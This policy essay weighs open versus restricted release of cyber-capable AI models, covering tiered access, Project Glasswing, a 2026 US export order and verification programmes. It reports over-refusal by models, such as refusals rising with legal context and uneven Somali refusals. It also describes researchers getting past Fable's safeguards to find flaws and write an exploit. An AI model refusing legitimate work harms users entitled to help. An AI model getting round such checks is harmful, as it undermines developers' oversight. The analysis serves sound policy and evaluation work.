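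Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI. But Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* gives separate evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. The model could exploit flaws in Firefox after the developers had published fixes but before users received them.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders can use the same models, which Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, answers that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face used an open model during an attack, but a hospital that cannot run one gets no protection from it until someone else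 uses it to build a product or a patch.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how a developer can measure marginal risk before publishing weights. Because users can retrain an open model, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, trying to make it dangerous, and tested the result. This partly answers the objection that safety tests do not cover altered versions. However, attackers will have years to improve on OpenAI's attempt, so the test may underestimate the risk.

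Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

It is alarming that gpt-oss performs close to experts, but its closeness to DeepSeek and Kimi matters more for marginal risk. An attacker who could already download R1 would gain little from gpt-oss on this measure. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability, and it released the model.

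Comparing gpt-oss with existing models also lets small risks add up, because the next developer can include gpt-oss in the baseline. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### How far open models are behind

The time gained by withholding a model's weights depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones, and estimates of this lag depend on what researchers test. AISI used cyber tasks, and Barry used an index of cyber ability. Epoch AI, a research group, has also compared general capability. So have Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and CAISI, in an evaluation described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

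| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Its lower figure for 2026 comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and they lack active defenders. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may slightly underestimate their capabilities.

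The lag also grows each day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

A model only a few months behind the strongest ones can be much less capable. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to write programs exploiting 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 averaged step 17, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

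But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards and might find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help. Comparing raw ability can therefore overstate the advantage that closed models give attackers.

### What a short lag means for the next model

Suppose a company releases a closed model in January and a rival publishes an equally capable open one in June. If the company had published its own weights in January, attackers would have had the capability five months earlier. If it publishes them in June, it adds much less risk. A short lag between closed and open models is therefore a good reason to publish older models but not the newest one, since defenders can use those five months to prepare.

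The rival might also never publish its weights, because it could change its policy or a government could intervene. If a developer releases its own weights because it expects the rival to do so soon, it makes certain an outcome that might not have happened.

Past lags between closed and open models are an uncertain guide to the lag after the next big advance. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models with unusually large gains in cyber ability. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made similarly strong abilities available to anyone, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The large jump did not keep closed models ahead for long, but this is only one case in one field. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities, and the lag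 could be different for abilities relevant to biological weapons.

Published comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. If a company's internal model is far ahead of anything on sale, open models may need much longer to catch up with it than the table suggests. A developer whose model could cause an irreversible catastrophe should look at what that particular model adds, because an average lag is of very little use in that case.

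### Tying openness to capability

One compromise is to publish weaker models and restrict stronger ones. Toh and Jain propose three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2 | Research, development and business | Registration and identity checks as capability rises | Open or restricted |
| 3 | The most capable systems and most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not public |

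An evaluator would rate a system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

A developer cannot get a dangerous model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. There is a capability ceiling above Tier 3, and nobody should build or deploy a system that exceeds it. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers, rather than leaving this to developers.

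The proposal classifies AI systems, but its conditions also affect who can use them. The Māori broadcaster would probably do well, since Tier 1 and the lower part of Tier 2 allow open weights. The dissident could not safely register her identity, so she would be limited to the weaker models. A volunteer who maintains important software might need a Tier 3 model to find flaws before criminals do, but Tier 3 is for vetted organisations and the volunteer may not belong to one. A small hospital could apply if it had staff to handle the paperwork.

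Tier 3 might also become very large. Toh and Jain's scale of autonomy moves a system towards Tier 3 if it can work for long periods with authority to act on its own. Many ordinary AI agents already do this, so a rule meant for defence and critical infrastructure could cover everyday office work.

The boundary also has to move over time. If regulators define Tier 3 as whatever is near the frontier, a dangerous capability drops into Tier 2 as soon as better models appear, even if defenders are not ready. If they fix the boundary at a certain level of danger, cheap models will eventually cross it, and the public will have tools that look increasingly outdated. A fixed boundary is better for preventing catastrophe, but regulators would need to lower a model's tier when defences improve.

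Commey adds that capability is an incomplete test, because two equally capable models can justify different forms of release if attackers have a substitute for only one of them. GLM-5.3, for example, remains available as a substitute whatever tier regulators assign to similar models.

Toh and Jain admit that restricting the strongest models concentrates power, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish anyway. They expect tiers to slow the spread of dangerous models and make it more expensive, which is a reasonable hope if the main publishers take part. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk does not yet cover open models.

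A developer also has a middle option between hosting a model and publishing it. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure and national emergency teams could keep a vetted model on their own machines without releasing it to the public. They would get privacy and protection from sudden refusals, and the developer would know who had a copy. However, every copy would be another target for thieves.

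## Choosing who gets restricted access

When a developer restricts access to a dangerous model, someone has to choose who gets it. Those left out face the same attackers and have to hope that a recipient will protect them. The most prominent example of restricted access is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations a cybersecurity model it considered too dangerous for the public.

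### Project Glasswing's first 200 partners

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The company had called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" in a draft blog post it accidentally published in March. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer similar models widely once it had better safeguards. In the meantime, about 50 partners used the model to search their own code for flaws.

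Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 each. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, as well as vendors whose code many other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

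Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to fill a few places if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters.

Ranking applicants by how many people an attack on their software would affect is less fair to small countries. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so an attack on software that ran every hospital there would affect fewer people than Anthropic's figure of 100 million, however many patients died. Anthropic did not describe the figure as a strict minimum, but a developer that ranks applicants this way will tend to favour companies with customers all over the world.

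The figure also does not measure how many people the programme protects. If 150 of the 200 partners each had 100 million people depending on them, the total would be 15 billion, nearly twice the world's population. Many people must therefore depend on several partners, while others may depend mainly on software that no partner maintains.

Anthropic itself expects that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that means only 200,000, the programme's coverage in June was:

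200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1%

If 500,000 needed the tools, it was 0.04%.

### Why access and protection differ

A model can protect far more people than have access to it. Giving it to one well-chosen partner, such as the company behind a phone's operating system, could protect more people than giving it to thousands of separate hospitals.

In August, Anthropic began offering more organisations the results of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest danger comes from users who can give the model any instruction. A user who only receives suggested patches or security alerts has much less opportunity to misuse it. Security companies therefore began building Mythos 5 into products that each perform one defensive task. Anthropic's business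 customers could also use it to scan code they owned, with a person approving each patch.

This is one of the better compromises between avoiding catastrophe and being fair, because it helps many more defenders while giving attackers little. But it only helps organisations that can pay for the products and have someone to install the patches.

Flaws must also be fixed once they are found. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone". Anthropic similarly says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. By November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

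OpenAI runs a programme called Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits, in which experts check a model's findings and help to write and test patches. It covers 41 open-source projects, whose maintainers decide which changes to accept. Anthropic gave $4 million in direct donations and then set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can pay for a lot of scanning and patch-writing but not for volunteers' time.

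Counts of partners and flaws cannot show whether protection has reached poorer countries or small maintainers. Better evidence would include:

- the share of computers in each country that had installed a patch 30 and 90 days after its release
- the number of flaws repaired in projects with only one or two maintainers, and the hours of unpaid work this took
- the amount of software used mainly in poorer countries, such as a national health-records system, that anyone had scanned at all
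- the number of break-ins that used flaws partners had already found, in countries with and without partners

Researchers could collect some of this data without Anthropic's help, since many servers reveal which version of a program they run. If patches reached Nairobi as quickly as New York, the 0.1% figure would matter much less. If they arrived months later, a published patch could make things worse for the people still waiting for it, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

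This way of sharing protection works less well in biology. A software company can send a patch to a billion phones overnight, but a laboratory developing a treatment for a local disease may need to work with the model directly. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for such researchers.

### Objections from countries left out

DIGITIMES's *Mythos sparks access fight as AI models become strategic assets* reports that the US government and more than 40 partners were the first to receive access. Other governments had reason to ask when their own defenders would get a chance to prepare.

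Tuhu Nugraha, who works on digital business and regulation in Indonesia, argues in *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (Modern Diplomacy) that restricted access divides countries into those that can examine a dangerous model early and those that can only react once it has spread. Poorer countries get less warning, although their public institutions may be less able to withstand an attack. They also have little say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable.

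One reply is that countries without access still receive the patches. This is a good reply for phones and web browsers, but it does not help a country whose digital identity system runs on locally written software. Nugraha lists digital identity among the areas that most need protection, along with finance, energy, telecommunications and public administration.

Another reply is that a longer list makes leaks more likely, like the one that involved an Anthropic contractor's employee. That risk justifies keeping the list short and checking everyone on it, but it doesn't justify filling the list with organisations from rich countries, since a well-run bank in Jakarta could be safer than a careless contractor in California.

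Anthropic extended the programme within two months and plans to expand it to more countries. That helps, but the 50 original partners had a head start over the next 150, and most countries were still waiting for access.

Much of what Nugraha asks for could be done without giving anyone the model. Countries could receive early warnings, take part in exercises and share information about weaknesses. Nugraha also wants them to bargain together through a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement". A developer would take very little risk by warning national emergency teams before a major release. The article does not measure how much later poorer countries install patches or how much more they suffer from attacks, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The complaint about influence would remain even if every patch arrived on time.

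European critics worry about dependence as well as exclusion. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* warns that an organisation that gets its best defences through a company's verification programme comes to rely on that programme. A European agency could pass every check and still lose its access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic first split one model into a public version, Claude Fable 5, and a restricted one, Claude Mythos 5. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for a few Glasswing partners.

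The difference comes largely from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous cyber work. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user sees a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless (the next section covers how often this happens and to whom).

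After the split, people without restricted access were shut out of much less. In April, people outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all, but from June they could use a model that was just as capable for most work. On a test of scientific research, the current version of Fable, 5.2, scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

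However, a split release depends on those safeguards. A developer that gives a model to 200 partners mainly has to worry about the partners. If it gives a filtered version of the same model to hundreds of millions of people, any one of them might find a way around the filters.

### The June order against foreign nationals

Three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The order cited national security but gave no details.

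Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

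Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the Amazon technique added almost no risk. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

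Government officials, by contrast, thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a security problem. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort" after officials had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate.

Their concern was reasonable, because a technique that reveals only minor flaws today might lead to a more serious one, and the model behind Fable's safeguards was far stronger than Haiku. But nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, so it matters that outside experts made it too.

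Even if the danger was real, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to deal with it. An American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one, but the order in effect treated a French hospital as a greater danger than an anonymous user in Ohio. The technique also bypassed Fable's safeguards, so it was little evidence of whether Mythos was safe with partners Anthropic had already vetted. The order probably used nationality because export controls were the legal tool available.

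The restrictions then ended in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department ends the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

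Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, also lists the order as lasting from 12 to 30 June. During those weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. A foreign power company that met all of Anthropic's requirements could therefore still have been waiting after some American partners had resumed work.

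Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, Americans lost access too, so the order had influential opponents in the United States from the first day. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If developers build these controls, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and it might last longer because fewer Americans would notice.

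### How US allies reacted

Several European politicians treated the order as proof that they could not rely on American AI. Bracy quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

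Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, describes calls for European independence from across the political spectrum. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting off access to foreign services was becoming normal. According to a Euronews headline (2026), the European Commission said the export controls "should not be discriminatory".

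Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). At the G7 summit that week, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, tried to keep allies on the list. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he led talks on offering the most advanced models through "trusted partners".

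These reactions matter for safety as well as fairness. A country that expects to lose access has more reason to build its own powerful model or rely on open weights, and either choice would make the technology harder to control. An order meant to keep a dangerous capability from foreign users could therefore help spread it, although it is too early to tell how much of the talk about independence will lead to new models.

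### The government's request about GPT-5.6

A government can also influence who gets access without issuing an order, as the US government did with the limited preview of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small group. It was the first time the government had asked this of an American AI company before a launch.

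OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms the request. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to a few "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of partners at 20. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

It is less clear who chose the partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance. In the same article, OpenAI says it shared names and the government gave feedback. But a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

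Both accounts could be accurate. No law forced OpenAI to agree, but the request was harder to refuse because the government had taken the best models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market two weeks earlier.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent because it keeps good tools from defenders and from partners in other countries. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan complained that it had no published criteria and no way to appeal, so a company or customer that the government disliked could be excluded without learning why.

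### Applying for access in late 2026

By late 2026, both companies accepted applications, so defenders no longer had to wait for an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access also allows authorised test attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access is for testing the most critical systems, such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

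OpenAI first called its programme Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work. Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models and covers authorised attacks. Red customers need separate approval for the strongest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched in November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first.

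The programmes differ most for people who work alone:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| What it gives them | Mythos 5.2 and other models, with fewer blocks on defensive work | Fewer refusals from some general models, but no cyber models |
| What they must provide | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a paid plan | Identity check, proof of being 18 or over, a physical security key and a paid plan |
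| After a rejection | They can reapply after seven days | They can retry if the system offers it, but support staff cannot overrule the decision |

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can handle the paperwork but leaves the independent maintainers whose code they use exposed to automated attacks. This is a fair criticism of GPT-6 Cyber, which individuals cannot apply for. Daybreak Blue also leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. The criticism applies less to Anthropic's programme, in which a lone maintainer can apply for Mythos 5.2 and should get an answer in about two days.

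### Who struggles to qualify

An open application form can still be unfair because of its requirements. Many open-source projects are informal groups with no legal existence, so they have no business registration number. Their maintainers can apply to Anthropic as individuals, but each approval covers only one person, and none of them can get a higher tier.

The requirements for Red Team Access can exclude capable small companies. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and supply a recent client reference or report. A new firm in Lagos could be very good at its work and meet none of these three requirements.

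Location can rule out an applicant. OpenAI says Daybreak is not available in every region and that it cannot approve people in unsupported regions under its current identity checks. Individuals also need a government document, which may be difficult for refugees to get or unsafe for dissidents to submit.

Fees matter less to an individual than to an organisation scanning a lot of code. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and a thorough search may use many millions. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support for poorly funded defenders, including water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers. OpenAI started with the United States and said it would extend the offer to partner countries later, so defenders in other countries had to wait again, even though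 many of them probably had less money.

Larger organisations often have trouble with data rules. Anthropic retains data from all participants except those that already have an exemption, so a hospital or ministry that cannot legally leave sensitive records with a foreign company may be unable to take part. OpenAI arranges deletion separately, and its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises organisations to settle this before they begin. Organisations must also pass a business check and, for Daybreak Red, make staff use a central login system.

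Hospitals without security staff usually hire an outside firm to do this work, but both companies limit approval to an organisation's own systems by default. The firm therefore needs further permission to use Mythos for its clients. Even a hospital with money, documents and an urgent need could depend on whether its contractor had applied correctly for that permission.

Most of these requirements have a good security reason. A physical key makes it much harder for a criminal to steal an approved account, and data retention helps a company notice if an approved customer starts attacking people. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity checks will not stop all misuse. Companies should help good applicants meet the requirements rather than abolish them.

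Mistakes are harder to excuse. OpenAI admits that it removed some people from Daybreak Blue after a technical problem in its verification process and told them to reapply. One of them wrote a post on the company's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, which says the user had had access for more than a month, reapplied and was found ineligible. Support staff said they could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. The first approval may have been the mistake, but the user had no way to find out. OpenAI does not say how many people this affected.

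### Criteria for choosing recipients

A developer that can admit only a few applicants should first consider exposure, or how many people would be harmed if an attacker got into the applicant's systems. Glasswing shows both the value of this criterion and its bias towards global companies. A developer could correct the bias by also considering what share of a country's population depends on the applicant, so that the supplier of the software used by every hospital in Kenya, for example, would rank very highly.

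Exposure is not enough, because access is useless to an organisation that cannot repair what it finds. The applicant's ability to deploy protection matters just as much, as does the chance that somebody else would protect the same people anyway:

extra people protected = people exposed × chance of deploying a fix in time × chance that nobody else would

Suppose the last place could go to a global software vendor or to a regional company that makes hospital software. These numbers are invented:

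| Recipient | People exposed | Chance of deploying in time | Chance that nobody else would | Extra people protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global vendor | 100 million | 80% | 10% | 8 million |
| Regional company | 12 million | 40% | 90% | 4.3 million |
| Regional company with an engineer to help | 12 million | 80% | 90% | 8.6 million |

The vendor is the better choice at first, but the regional company becomes the better choice if the developer also pays for an engineer who doubles the company's chance of deploying a fix. Counting each of the company's patients twice because they are worse off would have the same effect. A developer that picks the applicants best able to use the model will mostly pick rich ones. Offering help would let it choose from a much longer list.

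Security should be a minimum requirement, not one score added to the others, because an applicant that cannot keep its account secure puts everyone at risk, however many people it serves.

A developer should consider geographic spread separately, because ranking applicants one at a time may leave whole regions without a partner. It could reserve some places for national emergency teams or for vendors that serve countries without a partner. But the June order showed that one government can switch off access in every country at once. Installed patches remain after access ends, so a developer that wants its help to last should make sure partners share repairs quickly across borders.

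Applicants also need a way to appeal. At a minimum, a rejected defender should learn which requirement they failed and be able to ask someone who was not involved in the first decision to review it. A developer cannot explain every check in detail, since a criminal could use the explanation to improve their next application, but it could show the full reasons to an independent reviewer. The reviewer should have a deadline, because an appeal that takes six months does little to help someone defending a water system.

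Restricted access needs an end date. OpenAI said from the start that it hoped to open GPT-5.6 to everyone within weeks, and it did. Anthropic reasonably tied the wider release of Mythos-class abilities to better safeguards, but left itself to judge when they were good enough. A developer could set a date when the restriction ends unless the developer publishes evidence for extending it. That evidence should cover whether attackers can now get a similar model elsewhere.

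## Checking whether safeguards treat users equally

When a period of restricted access ends, the public usually gets the model with safeguards that vetted users don't have. Those safeguards make a wide release possible, but they hinder some people more than others. A novelist may never notice the filters on Claude Fable 5.2, while a toxicologist is often blocked by them. A model may also refuse harmless requests written in Somali and fail to refuse dangerous ones.

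### How a 1% error rate adds up

Suppose users send a model a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. This is a base-rate effect. Even an accurate test produces mostly false positives when the thing it tests for is very rare.

Now suppose the filter makes three times as many mistakes with one group, perhaps because its members write in a language the filter handles badly. A million requests from that group, again including 100 dangerous ones, would give these results:

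| | 1% error rate | 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 99 | 99 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | 29,997 |
| Legitimate requests blocked per dangerous one | About 101 | About 303 |

The extra 19,998 blocked requests don't make anybody safer.

The filter may still be worth having. If each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, 9,999 of them waste about 1,700 hours, which is very little compared with the harm from an engineered pandemic. But the total would be the same if one small group lost all of those hours, so a developer also needs to know who loses them. A developer who looks only at the overall error rate can miss this, because if the group with the 3% error rate sends a tenth of all requests, the overall rate is only 1.2%.

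### Requests that go to a weaker model

When safeguards block a request to a Fable model, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology or certain kinds of AI development now go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

This makes a wrongful block much less costly for most people, since Opus 5 can explain a blood test perfectly well. A chemist designing a new molecule may lose much more. The average burden on a group is therefore:

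burden = share of legitimate requests wrongly diverted × average loss from each diversion

Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Outside testers got very different figures because they asked different questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, mostly in science, while Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

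Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. A precise filter is hard to build because legitimate and dangerous biology can look the same. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

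In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This mainly helped people asking about symptoms, test results or schoolwork, and health professionals with clinical questions. Virologists and drug designers still get the weaker model for much of their work, so they probably make up a larger share of the remaining fallbacks. The original choice was reasonable because it gave programmers and many others a useful model sooner, but its drawbacks fell mostly on biologists.

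The safeguards also burden users in ways that are easy to miss. The classifiers check files and web pages that the model reads, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question is innocent. Once a conversation switches to Opus, it stays there until the user changes it back. Software companies that use Fable through its API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, their customers may get no answer. Anthropic also charges for some requests, including biology requests, that it blocks before the model has written anything. It does this to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but a researcher can end up paying for a wrongful refusal.

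OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model might then refuse everyone else less often. But anyone flagged by mistake would face extra refusals across many subjects, so it matters whether these mistakes mostly affect people from particular countries or professions.

### Wrongful refusals by language and profession

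*HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. It counted an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, which together account for about 14 of its 16 refusals.

The newer models refused far fewer questions. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. This is good evidence that developers can nearly eliminate outright refusals of medical questions, although it doesn't show that the answers were equally good in every language.

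Stating a profession can make refusals more likely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court could run on its own computers. The requests came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers compared each model's answers with and without an opening statement that mentioned a supreme court, using 200 texts for each combination of topic, language and opening. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused these shares:

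| Topic | French, no context | French, supreme court | German, no context | German, supreme court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 15% | 40% | 13% | 54% |
| Sexual content | 9% | 56% | 6% | 59% |
| Harm | 10% | 33% | 12% | 40% |
| Unethical acts | 15% | 41% | 18% | 48% |
| Illegal acts | 35% | 62% | 33% | 61% |

With the extra context, average refusals rose from 17% to 46% in French and from 16% to 52% in German, even though a court has an obvious reason to discuss violence and the context should have made the model more willing to help. Google's Gemma 4 had much smaller increases, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the context. The increase for Apertus, a Swiss model, was much smaller in German than in French. A court could therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing another model, but somebody would have to test the models first.

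Safeguards can interfere with court work by adding disclaimers as well as by refusing requests. In the translation tests in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused some requests, while Llama, Apertus and Gemma sometimes added disclaimers. The researchers recorded the languages of the original text, the translation and the instructions separately. Other tests should do the same, because a user may give instructions in English about a document in Italian.

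There is less evidence about dialect and stated identity. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hate speech to remove the hateful content, and found substantially more wrongful refusals in Spanish. Sentence length did not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that informal language or idioms might, in which case speakers of some dialects would face more refusals than others. A tester could check for dialect or identity effects by changing only the dialect of a request, or only a sentence about who the user is.

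### Weak protection in Somali

A safeguard can also fail by letting dangerous requests through. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. A Claude model sorted most of the answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear output, and Dahir, a native speaker, checked a sample. Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali requests:

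| Model | Harmful requests refused, English | Harmful requests refused, Somali | Unclear answers to harmful requests, Somali | Harmless requests refused, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 81% | 0% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 30% | 4% |

The gaps in refusals are very large, but most of the Somali answers that were not refusals were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. Dahir found only 30 cases of harmful help among the 400 Somali answers, and only nine of those were coherent passages written mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, the model best at Somali. So the danger could grow as models learn a language, unless their safeguards improve too.

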